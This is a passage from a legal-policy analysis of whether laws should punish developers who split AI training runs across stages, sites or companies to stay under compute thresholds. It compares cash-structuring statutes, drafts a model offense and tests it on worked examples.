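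Marin began a much larger run in August 2026. The model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and Marin expected to finish the initial training on December 1, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife set up the foundation that donated the computing power. Open Athena, the nonprofit that employs Marin's engineers, wants academics to be able to study models close to the size of the most advanced ones.

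Hall (2026) explains in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the project also has software that can use computing power anywhere in the world. A regulator might find jobs in several countries suspicious, but anyone can follow this run online while it is in progress. An article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), gives the run's total as about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than five times the total for Covenant-72B.

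Other groups start from someone else's published weights. Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by further training QwQ-32B, an existing model. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), more than 800 machines generated examples of reasoning for it to learn from. Crawford reports in *Lila Sciences and Anyscale Achieve 1M-Token Training with GLM-5.3-Flash* that the two companies used 64 chips to train a published model on much longer sequences, which scientific data often requires.

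When several organizations add compute to one model in turn, their work looks like a single run split among separate companies. Evidence that they had no plan with the original developer and only downloaded its weights would clear them. The absence of a plan is difficult to prove directly, but investigators could check for payments, contracts and messages between the companies.

### Who comes near a threshold

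| Project | Training compute in FLOP | Share of the EU threshold | Under the draft treaty's general limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B | 6.6 × 10^20 | 0.007% | No approval needed |
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.3% | Needs approval |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% | Needs approval |
| Snowball, first stage | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.2% | Needs approval |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5% | Needs approval |
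| Marin's 535-billion-parameter model | 2.7 × 10^24 | 27% | Banned |

California's threshold is ten times the EU's, so even the Marin run is below 3 percent of it. University machines are usually smaller still. *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2* (Marlowe, 2026) reports that Stanford's Marlowe cluster used 192 H100s for its first large dedicated run. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would need almost five years to reach 10^25 operations.

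The companies most likely to attract suspicion in the EU today are probably those that can rent a few thousand H100s for several months, because they can train a model in stages that each stay below 10^25 FLOP but together slightly exceed it. Under California's law, companies with tens of thousands of chips would face the same problem.

Volunteer projects may not stay small. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet were about 1,000 times smaller than those for the most advanced models but growing about twentyfold a year. At that rate, the largest volunteer runs would grow from the size of Covenant-72B to the EU threshold in about a year. But the more recent Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B runs were smaller than Covenant-72B, and Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks will match the largest companies this decade.

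Epoch AI also considered Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak, it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A training run of that size would be over the EU's threshold but well under California's. The resulting model might be weaker than its compute suggests, since Epoch AI estimates that splitting a run among 10,000 machines could require six times as many operations to reach the same performance.

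### Requiring an evasive purpose

A purpose requirement protects a volunteer who joins a run out of curiosity and a company that split its training because it could not find enough chips in one place. It matters most when a project is large enough to cross a threshold, because participants can no longer defend themselves by showing that the run was too small.

The drawback is that some developers who split a run to evade the law will go free, since the split itself proves little and a careful company may never write down its real reason. It could also prepare an excuse, for example by recording an electricity shortage that it could easily have solved. Investigators can test an excuse like this by checking, for example, whether the company asked for more power or left chips idle elsewhere.

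The requirement also doesn't prevent an investigation. A small, innocent research group could still spend months answering questions, so it needs protections that apply earlier.

### Declaring the combined total

A legislature could create a safe harbor that protects developers from prosecution for splitting a training run. To qualify, a developer would have to tell the regulator which stages, sites and accounts belong to one model, and estimate their combined compute, before crossing the threshold. The regulator would then already have the information that structuring is meant to hide.

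For a project like Marin, this would take little more than sending the regulator a link. A commercial developer would have to reveal its plans to the government, so it would need assurance that the government would keep them confidential.

The main drawback is that the regulator would depend on the developer's own figures, which it could only partly check against cloud providers' records. Chips that count their own operations could help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

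A dishonest developer could declare too little and then cite the declaration as proof of good faith. It could also declare every project as potentially enormous, so that no later split would count against it and the regulator would have too many declarations to read. Protection should therefore depend on the developer giving an honest estimate that identifies the planned stages, and updating it if the plan changes.

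The safe harbor should cover only the splitting. A developer that declares 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP still has to perform any safety tests required above 10^26. If the law bans runs of that size, declaring one doesn't make it legal.

### Asking before training

Some developers could estimate their total compute accurately and still not know whether the law adds the parts together. For example, a company that further trains someone else's model might not know whether sharing data with the original developer makes them partners. An advance ruling would let the company describe its plan and get a binding answer before it rents any chips.

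The regulator would need staff who understand both training and company law, and they would have to work quickly. If developers may treat the regulator's silence as permission, they can submit plans when the office is busiest, but if silence means refusal, a university might lose its turn on a shared cluster while it waits. A short deadline, with one extension for complicated cases, would be a reasonable compromise.

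A developer could also submit many versions of a plan to learn how much it can coordinate with another company before their work is legally counted together. Rulings should therefore protect a developer only if it disclosed all the important facts and followed the plan it submitted. Publishing the rulings without names would help groups that can't afford specialist lawyers, but it would also help evaders.

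### Ignoring small stages

A minimum size would save regulators and researchers a lot of paperwork. If the law ignored any stage below 1 percent of the threshold (10^23 FLOP in the EU), it would ignore Pluralis-8B and INTELLECT-1 entirely, as well as most small adjustments to published models.

A developer could exploit this by making every stage small enough to be ignored. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would need just over 120 such stages, which is inconvenient but possible. The law could count small stages once their total for one model reached, say, 10 percent of the threshold. It could also deny the exemption to any developer that sized its stages to qualify for it, but that would bring back the difficulty of proving purpose.

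The minimum should apply to stages of the model's training, not to each participant's share. If the work on Covenant-72B had been divided equally among 70 participants, each would have done less than 7 × 10^21 FLOP. A minimum per participant would exempt a run of almost any size if enough participants joined.

### Contributors who don't know the total

A person who lends a graphics card to a project may not know how much training the other participants are doing. The law should not punish her unless she knew that the run was split to evade a threshold and she meant to help. This would protect ordinary contributors to projects like Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B if such projects grew large enough for a threshold to matter.

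A rule that protected only people who could not know the total compute would be too narrow. Anyone could have calculated the total from the figures Templar published, but a participant may not have done so or known about European law. Not all contributors are hobbyists, however. Cruz estimates that the eight B200 chips expected of each Covenant participant cost about $50 an hour to rent, so some may be businesses that can afford legal advice.

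The duty to count compute should fall on whoever organizes the run. Avraham and colleagues describe a system with no single owner, but Pluralis ran the program that admitted new machines and the services that saved the model and monitored progress, so it was in a good position to know the total.

If a project really has no organizer, protecting unwitting contributors may leave the regulator with nobody to charge. An organizer could also deliberately keep participants ignorant, or a company could pose as many unrelated volunteers. Lidin and colleagues counted participants by their identification numbers on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and those numbers can change owners. Protection should not extend to organizers or to contributors who deliberately avoid learning the truth.

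### Correcting a late report

Honest developers can cross a threshold without realizing it because they add small updates over several years or estimate their compute badly. Estimates differ even for the public Marin run. The usual formula gives about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP with Open Athena's figure of 18 trillion tokens, while Huxiu gives 2.7 × 10^24 for 18.75 trillion. A difference of that size could determine whether a run near a threshold is counted as above or below it.

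A developer that finds such a mistake should have a short period, perhaps 30 days, to report it without facing criminal charges. Otherwise the developer would have a reason to keep quiet, and the regulator might never learn about the model.

Developers might wait to see whether anyone noticed, and a late report, like Canon's merger filing, may leave the regulator no chance to intervene. The protection should therefore end once the regulator starts asking questions, and it should not cover a developer that delayed on purpose. A moderate civil penalty for late reports would discourage delay without making it too expensive to come forward.

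### A hearing before a seizure

An AI regulator that seized chips or stopped a run before hearing from the developer would repeat the IRS's mistake with Carole Hinders. Cruz gives a price of $50 an hour for eight B200s, so leaving 10,000 of these chips idle would cost about $1.5 million a day.

Before a hearing, the regulator should normally be limited to ordering a developer to preserve its records and saved weights. The developer can still continue training and might release the model or send it abroad. A judge cannot undo a release once other people have copies of the weights, so the regulator should be able to ask a judge to forbid any release or transfer for a few days, until both sides can be heard. If the law bans the training run outright, a judge may also need to pause it, but only on specific evidence and with a prompt hearing.

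A developer could abuse this protection by asking for delays while it continues training. The judge could require the developer to pause training during any delay.

Seizing a contributor's machine in a volunteer run would deprive her of her computer but do very little to stop the training. The Pluralis run kept going through more than 600 departures.

### Would the offense still deter open research?

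Even with these protections, the offense might discourage open and academic collaboration. A university lawyer who reads that splitting a training run can be a crime may advise against joining a shared project without first checking whether the project is large enough for the offense to apply. Small groups can't easily afford a second opinion, while the companies most able to evade a threshold already employ lawyers.

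Kryś and colleagues describe benefits of decentralized training that could be lost. It might let people use private data, such as conversations, vehicle data and security camera recordings, without handing the data to a central company. Medical records are another obvious case, though not one of their examples. They also think collectively owned models could reduce the power of the largest AI companies.

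The usual reply is that very few projects come near the limits. That is convincing for the EU and California today, since even Marin's run could use almost four times as much compute before reaching 10^25. But it reassures only people who know the numbers, so the law should state that the offense cannot apply if the whole model stays below the threshold.

The reply fails for the draft treaty because Marin's run is 2.7 times the treaty's limit. The run's organizers divide and publish their work for entirely open reasons, but protection against a false accusation of splitting would not help them, because the treaty would prohibit the run even if they trained the model all at once in one building. If a legislature with such a low limit wants research like this to continue, it has to raise the limit or grant an exemption.

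## Drafting an offense for split AI training and testing it on examples

Splitting a cash transaction could keep a bank from having to report it, but splitting a training run usually doesn't remove a developer's duties under the EU AI Act or California's SB 53, because both laws add up the compute from all stages. A separate crime would therefore add little to those two laws. It would add more where cloud providers do the reporting, where a limit applies to each run or site, or where independent companies share the work.

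The table compares the older laws against splitting with the AI rules.

| Rule | Who bears the duty | Unit counted | Proof of purpose | How it joins actors | Sanction | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. cash structuring | The bank reports; the customer must not evade | Cash at one bank in one day for the report; any amounts on any days for the offense | Purpose of evading the report | Anyone who structures or assists for that purpose | Up to 5 years in prison, or 10 in aggravated cases | The IRS seized lawful money before asking for explanations |
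| Australian cash structuring | The bank or other business reports; the customer must not avoid it | Two or more small transactions | Inferred from the pattern, unless the defendant proves another main purpose | Covers people who cause others to make the transactions | Up to 5 years in prison | A defendant with mixed motives may have to prove innocence |
| U.S. chemical structuring | The seller keeps records | One customer's purchases, usually in a month | Intent to evade | Buyer and seller each answer for their own intent | Up to 10 years in prison | One seller can't see another's sales |
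| U.S. cold medicine limits | Store and buyer | Grams per person | None | Doesn't join them | Criminal for a buyer who knowingly exceeds the limit | Groups of buyers got around it |
| U.S. merger rule | Both companies | The deal in substance | Purpose of avoiding the filing or wait | By who has the benefits and risks of ownership | Civil penalty for each day | Penalties may be too small to deter |
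| EU platform rule | The platform company | One service's size and users | Aim of getting around the thresholds | Joins the parts of one company's service | Designation despite the split | Little enforcement so far |
| EU AI Act | The provider | All compute behind one model, with exceptions | None | Counts work done on the provider's behalf | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Independent companies that each add less than a third may all escape |
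| California's SB 53 | The developer | Original run and later modifications | None | Adds up affiliates' revenue | Civil penalty of up to $1 million | Unclear whose compute counts when unaffiliated companies take turns |
| Draft treaty | Governments | Each training run | None for runs; an aim to evade for splitting up chips | Joins chips that work together | Trade sanctions and, as a last resort, force | Unclear whether stages add up; bans some open research |

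The laws that punish an evasive purpose with prison all concern a report or record that a bank or seller makes about a customer. Merging companies and large platforms have to notify the government themselves, and the rules for them disregard the split and apply the ordinary duty to notify. Most AI developers also have to notify the government themselves, which is a reason to doubt that an offense modeled on cash structuring is needed for them.

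### Is a new crime needed?

If an EU provider trains a model in three stages that total 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and tells no one, it has already broken its duty to notify the European Commission. A structuring charge for the same failure would be harder to win, because the prosecutor would have to establish the same total and also prove why the provider divided the work.

The new charge could carry a heavier penalty, including prison for executives. But a legislature can get that more directly by criminalizing deliberate failure to notify. The Frontier Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would allow civil or criminal penalties for companies that don't comply, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would also base audits on a company's revenue and resources, which don't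 change when the company splits a training run.

A developer that hides its total compute by splitting a training run does something worse than one that merely forgets to file. A judge can treat the concealment as a reason for a higher sentence without convicting the developer of a second crime.

One example from American law seems to point the other way. People who carry large amounts of cash across the border must file a report themselves, and failing to file it is an offense. Yet in 1992 Congress also prohibited structuring in this setting, in what is now 31 U.S.C. § 5324(c). The prohibition is useful because a traveler who carries the money in small amounts on separate trips may never owe a report. A separate structuring offense is therefore redundant only if the person who splits the activity also owes the report and the law adds the parts together.

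#### When cloud providers report

Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them. Suppose a law requires providers to report any customer that uses more than 10^26 FLOP on their machines to train a model, but places no duty on the customer. If a developer splits a 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP run among three providers so that each share stays under the threshold, neither the developer nor the providers break the law. The same gap appeared in *Anzalone*, the 1985 case of the Boston customer who split his purchases of bank checks.

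The simplest repair is to make the developer report as well. A second, borrowed from banking law, is to require identification at a lower amount than the one that triggers a report. Since 1988, according to the U.S. Code, banks have had to verify the identity of anyone who pays $3,000 or more in cash for checks or money orders, including in a group of purchases made at about the same time. The bank keeps the record and gives it to the Treasury on request. Cloud providers could similarly record every customer who uses more than, say, 10^24 FLOP, which would help a regulator who suspected a split to detect it. But if the customer still has no duty to report, the regulator could discover the split and have nothing to charge anyone with, so a structuring offense does fill a gap here.

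#### When the limit applies to a run or a site

The draft treaty limits each training run, while a bill published by the U.S. Congress bases its limit on data centers. The bill defines a covered data center as a set of "physically co-located machines" with a certain maximum computing capacity. Under that wording, a company that put half of its machines in another city could have two smaller data centers, neither of them covered. Scher and colleagues' treaty avoids this by also grouping chips that work together, wherever they are.

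A better definition is preferable to a crime here because it covers split training without any inquiry into motive. The legislature may also have good reasons to limit each site. If it cares about what a single building could do, or how much electricity that building draws, two smaller buildings may be what it wants. An offense makes sense only if the legislature is worried about the size of the whole project and can't write a rule that counts the whole.

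#### When separate companies share the work

*The Great American AI Act*, a June 2026 discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, refers in its definitions to entities under "common control" with one another. A common-control test stops a developer from evading a threshold by handing one stage of training to a company it owns, but it doesn't cover two independent companies that agree to take turns training a model.

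The case for a new offense is strongest when companies agree to split a training run among themselves. Ordinary conspiracy law may not help, because it usually requires an agreement to do something unlawful, and each company's share may be lawful. An aggregation rule could add the shares together, but it would have to refer to the companies' agreement. Otherwise it would also cover strangers who merely use the same published weights.

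A civil rule could do that too, so what a crime adds is the threat of prison for the executives who sign the agreement.

#### When the law bans the training

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a temporary pause on other advanced systems. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence by what a system can do or "can easily be modified" to do. Developers can't evade this part of the bill by splitting the training, because the finished model has the same abilities either way.

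The pause, by contrast, would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, which reports that the bill is still in committee. A developer might try to stay under that threshold by splitting the training. The sponsors seem to have expected this kind of evasion, since ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that the penalties cover people who circumvent the restrictions as well as people who violate them. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

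The required state of mind is much lower than in the cash offense. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says the prison terms apply to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who "recklessly" violate the law. Recklessness generally means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. That standard may be defensible for someone who trains a banned system, because the system is equally dangerous whatever its maker intended, but it is a poor one for circumvention. A person who stays within the wording of a limit does wrong only if their purpose is to evade it. A court that doesn't require proof of that purpose may punish an engineer who split a training run because of a power shortage.

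A ban also makes timing more important. If authorities have to wait until the total passes the limit, the banned model will already exist, so they need to be able to act when the first stage is finished and the second is booked. A law against attempts would let them do this if the ban counts cumulative compute. If the ban counts each run separately, the plan isn't an attempt to violate it, and only a structuring offense would cover the plan.

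The case for a new crime is therefore fairly narrow. A legislature should first put the duty on the developer and count total compute across training runs, since neither rule depends on emails to prove intent. A new offense is worth considering mainly for the remaining cases, which are agreements between independent companies, providers' reports, and bans that the legislature has some reason to apply run by run.

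### A model offense

The following text is this reference's own illustration. It does not come from any statute or bill.

> **Splitting the training of an AI model to evade a compute threshold**
>
> (1) A person commits an offense by dividing the training of one model, or by agreeing with others to divide it, if:
>
> (a) the parts together exceed a compute threshold, or will exceed it once the parts already begun or booked are complete;
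>
> (b) the person knows that the law imposes a duty or ban above that threshold, whether on that person or on someone else; and
>
> (c) the person divides the training to keep the duty or ban from applying, and would not otherwise have divided it in that way.
>
> (2) Training by different people counts as the training of one model only if they agreed to produce that model together.
>
> (3) A person who helps someone else divide training commits the offense only if the helper knows of the purpose in paragraph (1)(c) and intends to further it.
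>
> (4) A person does not commit the offense if, before the total passes the threshold, that person declares it to the regulator and meets every duty that applies to the whole model.
>
> (5) The duty or ban must be one that this country imposes, and the person must divide the training, or carry out part of it, in this country.

#### One model

As in *Lang*, the prosecution has to identify the whole that the defendant divided. Here that is the model, and a later training stage belongs to the same model if it started from an earlier stage's weights.

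The offense could instead refer to a whole project. This would cover a company that trains several smaller models and sells them as one system, which the model text does not cover unless the company combines their weights. But a project also includes abandoned attempts, experiments and tools, and a team may not know which of them a prosecutor would later count. That uncertainty may be tolerable in a reporting rule, but in a criminal law it is better to miss some cases than to leave developers unsure what counts.

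#### A total above the threshold

There is no offense if all the parts together stay below the threshold, which protects most university and volunteer projects.

Paragraph (1)(a) includes parts that the developer has booked, because a court can check a booking. It does not include a stage that the developer only hoped to pay for, so a developer that stops early and vaguely expects to continue commits no offense at that point. If it later books the next stage, its purpose when it stopped becomes relevant.

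The two usual ways of estimating compute can put the same run on opposite sides of the threshold, so the regulator should prescribe one in advance. The developer's own planning estimate would still be useful evidence of intent, because people don't usually bother to evade a threshold they think they are under.

Thresholds can also change partway through a staged training run. Under the draft treaty, the head of the coalition's technical body could change the limits immediately in urgent cases, for up to 30 days without further approval. A developer whose run was now above the new limit would have to obey it from then on, but could not have split the earlier stages to evade a limit that did not yet exist.

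#### Knowledge of the duty

The defendant must know that training above the threshold triggers some legal duty, even if that duty falls on the cloud provider. He does not have to know that splitting the training is a crime. Congress adopted the same rule for structuring cash transactions after *Ratzlaf*.

Large developers have lawyers who would know the law anyway, so a stricter requirement that defendants knew their conduct was a crime would mainly help minor participants, such as volunteers who lend a machine. Paragraph (3) protects these participants better because it bases liability on what they knew about the plan rather than their knowledge of criminal law.

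#### Purpose and mixed motives

Under paragraph (1)(c), the prosecution must prove both that the developer wanted to keep the duty from applying and that this aim affected how it divided the work.

Suppose a company trains at three sites because no single site has enough electricity, and its managers are glad that no site reaches the threshold. The company is not guilty, because it would have used three sites even without the threshold. It is still not guilty if its managers would have split the run to avoid the law even with unlimited electricity. Either reason was then enough by itself, and the text favors the developer in such cases.

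Now suppose using three sites would save the company $2 million but delay the model by a month. Managers reject the plan because the month is worth more than that. Then a lawyer mentions that the plan would also avoid the report, and they change their minds. They would not have chosen the plan without the threshold, so the company is guilty even though it had a real commercial reason. Under the Australian test, it might escape liability if it could show that saving money was its dominant purpose. It is easier to tell from budgets and earlier plans what the company would have done without the threshold than which motive dominated.

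#### Helpers

Senator Josh Hawley's U.S. Senate bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025), would punish anyone who "willfully" violates its import and export bans, "willfully" attempts or "willfully" conspires to do so, or "aids and abets" a violation. Because the bill omits "willfully" before "aids and abets", its plain wording could seem to require a less guilty state of mind for helpers than for the person they help, though courts might read the word in.

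The model text states expressly what a helper must know. An engineer who runs the stages on someone else's schedule commits no offense unless she knows why the schedule looks that way and means to help. The same goes for a cloud salesperson who divides an order because the customer asked for three invoices. A lawyer who tells a client that the duty starts at 10^26 has only explained the law, but she is helping if she then drafts a schedule solely to keep each provider below that number.

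The model text leaves out the penalty, which should depend on whether the threshold triggers a notification or a ban.

### Three clouds

In these examples, unless stated otherwise, a country requires cloud providers to report any customer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP on their machines. Developers have no reporting duty of their own, and the country has enacted the model offense.

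A developer trains a 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model on three clouds, using 4 × 10^25 FLOP on each. Before starting, it tells the regulator the combined total and accepts every duty that applies to a model of that size. The developer is not guilty because it made this declaration.

This would be true even if the developer wanted to avoid the providers' reports. It might not want any one provider to learn how large its next model is, since, as Heim and colleagues point out, many prominent AI companies are cloud providers or partner with them. Paragraph (4) is meant to keep this developer from being convicted when the regulator has known everything from the beginning. That could happen if the offense copied the cash statute and prohibited splitting "for the purpose of evading" a report.

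In a variant of this example, the developer declares nothing. Investigators find a message from the research director that reads, "Keep every provider under 10^26 so none of them has to report us." They also find that the developer rejected one provider's offer to supply enough chips for the whole run at a lower price. The developer and the director are both guilty. The message gives the threshold as the reason for the split, and the rejected offer makes it hard to claim that the developer would have used three clouds anyway.

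The verdict could change without the offer. If no provider had more than a third of the chips the developer needed, the developer would have had to use several clouds whatever the director wrote. A prosecutor who finds an incriminating message should therefore ask the providers what they had available. In the EU, the developer itself would have to report the total regardless of the offer or the message, and the message would mainly affect the size of the fine.

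### One run at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Another developer trains a model in a single run on one cloud. According to a memo, it chose 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP "to stay out of the reporting regime." The developer is not guilty, because it did not split the training.

The developer commits no offense because it has built a smaller model, which is what a threshold encourages. Some people will find this frustrating, since the memo proves an evasive purpose about as clearly as any document could. The difference in ability may be slight, and the developer might make up for it by letting the model use more computing power when it answers questions. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount for answering can replace about 99 percent of the training compute, so replacing 5 percent should be comparatively easy. A regulator that worries about this needs a different threshold or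 a test of what models can do, because punishing developers over such memos would only lead them to stop writing them.

The regulator may still check the compute calculation. If the run actually took 1.1 × 10^26 operations, the provider should have reported it, and the developer may have given the provider a false figure. Giving a false figure would be a separate wrong, like causing a bank to file a false report.

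If the developer adds 1 × 10^25 operations six months later, the total passes the threshold and the training has two parts. The developer is then guilty only if it had already planned the addition when it first stopped training, and stopped there to avoid the report.

### Two companies that pass weights between them

Company A trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and sends the weights to company B, which adds another 6 × 10^25. Under a contract signed before A started, both companies receive the finished model and each must stop "below the applicable reporting level." A had enough chips to do all the training itself. Both companies are guilty of the offense, even though neither owns any part of the other.

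The contract decides the case because it shows two elements of the offense, that A and B agreed to produce one model together and that they chose where to divide the training because of the reporting threshold. Without the clause about the threshold, prosecutors would need other evidence of purpose. If A and B had split the training because A had run out of chips and B had spare ones, the same exchange of weights would be an ordinary joint venture.

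If A had instead published its weights and B had downloaded them, neither would be guilty, even if B knew that the total would pass 10^26, because there was no agreement.

The offense would matter less in the EU, where B has added far more than a third and would normally have to notify the Commission of the full 1.2 × 10^26. The offense would be more useful there against a hidden agreement among several companies that each stay below a third.

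### A chain of university fine-tunes

This example uses the 10^25 FLOP threshold, because universities rarely come near the higher one. A company publishes a model trained with 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Five universities then fine-tune it in turn, each starting from the latest published version and adding 1 × 10^23 FLOP. The fifth university's version has a total of 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

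None of the universities is guilty. They never agreed to produce the fifth version together, so under paragraph (2) their work does not count as training one model. This is true even if the fifth university added up the total from the published figures.

There is little reason to want a different result, since each university added about 1 percent of the original compute. Pistillo and Villalobos say it is generally accepted that fine-tuning adjusts a model's general abilities more than it increases them, although it can greatly improve performance on a narrow task. In all three families of fine-tuned models they plot, fine-tuning took less than 10 percent of the original training compute.

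A joint grant would make the case harder. If the five universities had applied together for money to produce one final model, they would have agreed to produce it, so their compute would be combined, though still not with the company's. Their total of 5 × 10^23 would be far below the threshold. If the company had joined the application, the total would be over the threshold, and the universities' defense would rest on the purpose requirement. An application that assigned each university the subject it knew best would easily show that they had not split the work to evade the threshold.

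The universities would be worse off under a ban that counted all earlier training and punished recklessness. A researcher who downloaded the fourth version without checking its history might have ignored an obvious risk. She could face the same charge as the head of an AI company, even though she contributed 1 percent of the compute.

### Stages in two countries

A developer based in country X trains the first half of its 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model there. It then copies the weights to a data center in country Y, which has no threshold and no structuring offense, and trains the second half. Its records show that it moved only to keep the provider in X from having to report. The developer is guilty under X's law, regardless of Y's, because it divided the training in X to avoid a duty imposed by X.

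It matters a great deal to enforcement. Extradition treaties commonly require that the conduct be a crime in both countries, so if the executives who made the decision live in Y, X may be unable to bring them to trial. X could still fine the company's offices or seize assets in its territory, if the company has any there. X would also need the data center's records, and a provider in Y might not have to hand them over.

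If the developer had moved the entire run to Y, it would have avoided the report without committing an offense, because it would not have divided anything. The offense would therefore punish a company for moving half of its work out of X but not for moving all of it. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work may migrate to countries with weaker oversight unless many countries adopt the same rules. A structuring offense in one country could slightly increase that risk.

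X has a few ways to reduce the problem without Y's help. It could attach the duty to selling the model instead of training it, as the EU largely does. A provider that wants to sell in the EU has to count the training compute wherever it was used, so it gains nothing by moving a stage abroad. This works only for models that someone wants to sell in X, and a developer that keeps its model for its own use could ignore the duty.

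X could also control the movement of weights across its border, much as American law requires travelers to report large amounts of cash. The Hawley bill would go further and prohibit exports of AI technology to China. If Y were China, sending the weights there would probably violate that bill no matter how the developer had split the training. But customs officers can find a suitcase of cash more easily than they can detect a file transfer, and a border rule would also burden every researcher who has colleagues abroad.

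A treaty could solve the extradition problem by requiring every member to enact the same offense. Governments usually turn a treaty promise into a rule for companies by passing an implementing law, and Scher and colleagues mention the one the United States passed in 1998 after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their draft already makes each government responsible for training by anyone within its jurisdiction. A government that discovered a run over the limit would have to halt it and report it to the coalition. The draft relies on denying AI chips to countries that refuse to join, which would leave Y with few machines for training the second half.

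Even with matching laws, some projects would be hard to stop. Ansari describes a "no off-switch problem" in peer-to-peer training, where a regulator has no single point of control to target. If volunteers in X and 29 other countries were training a model together, X could convict an organizer who lived there, but the machines in the other 29 would keep training the model.
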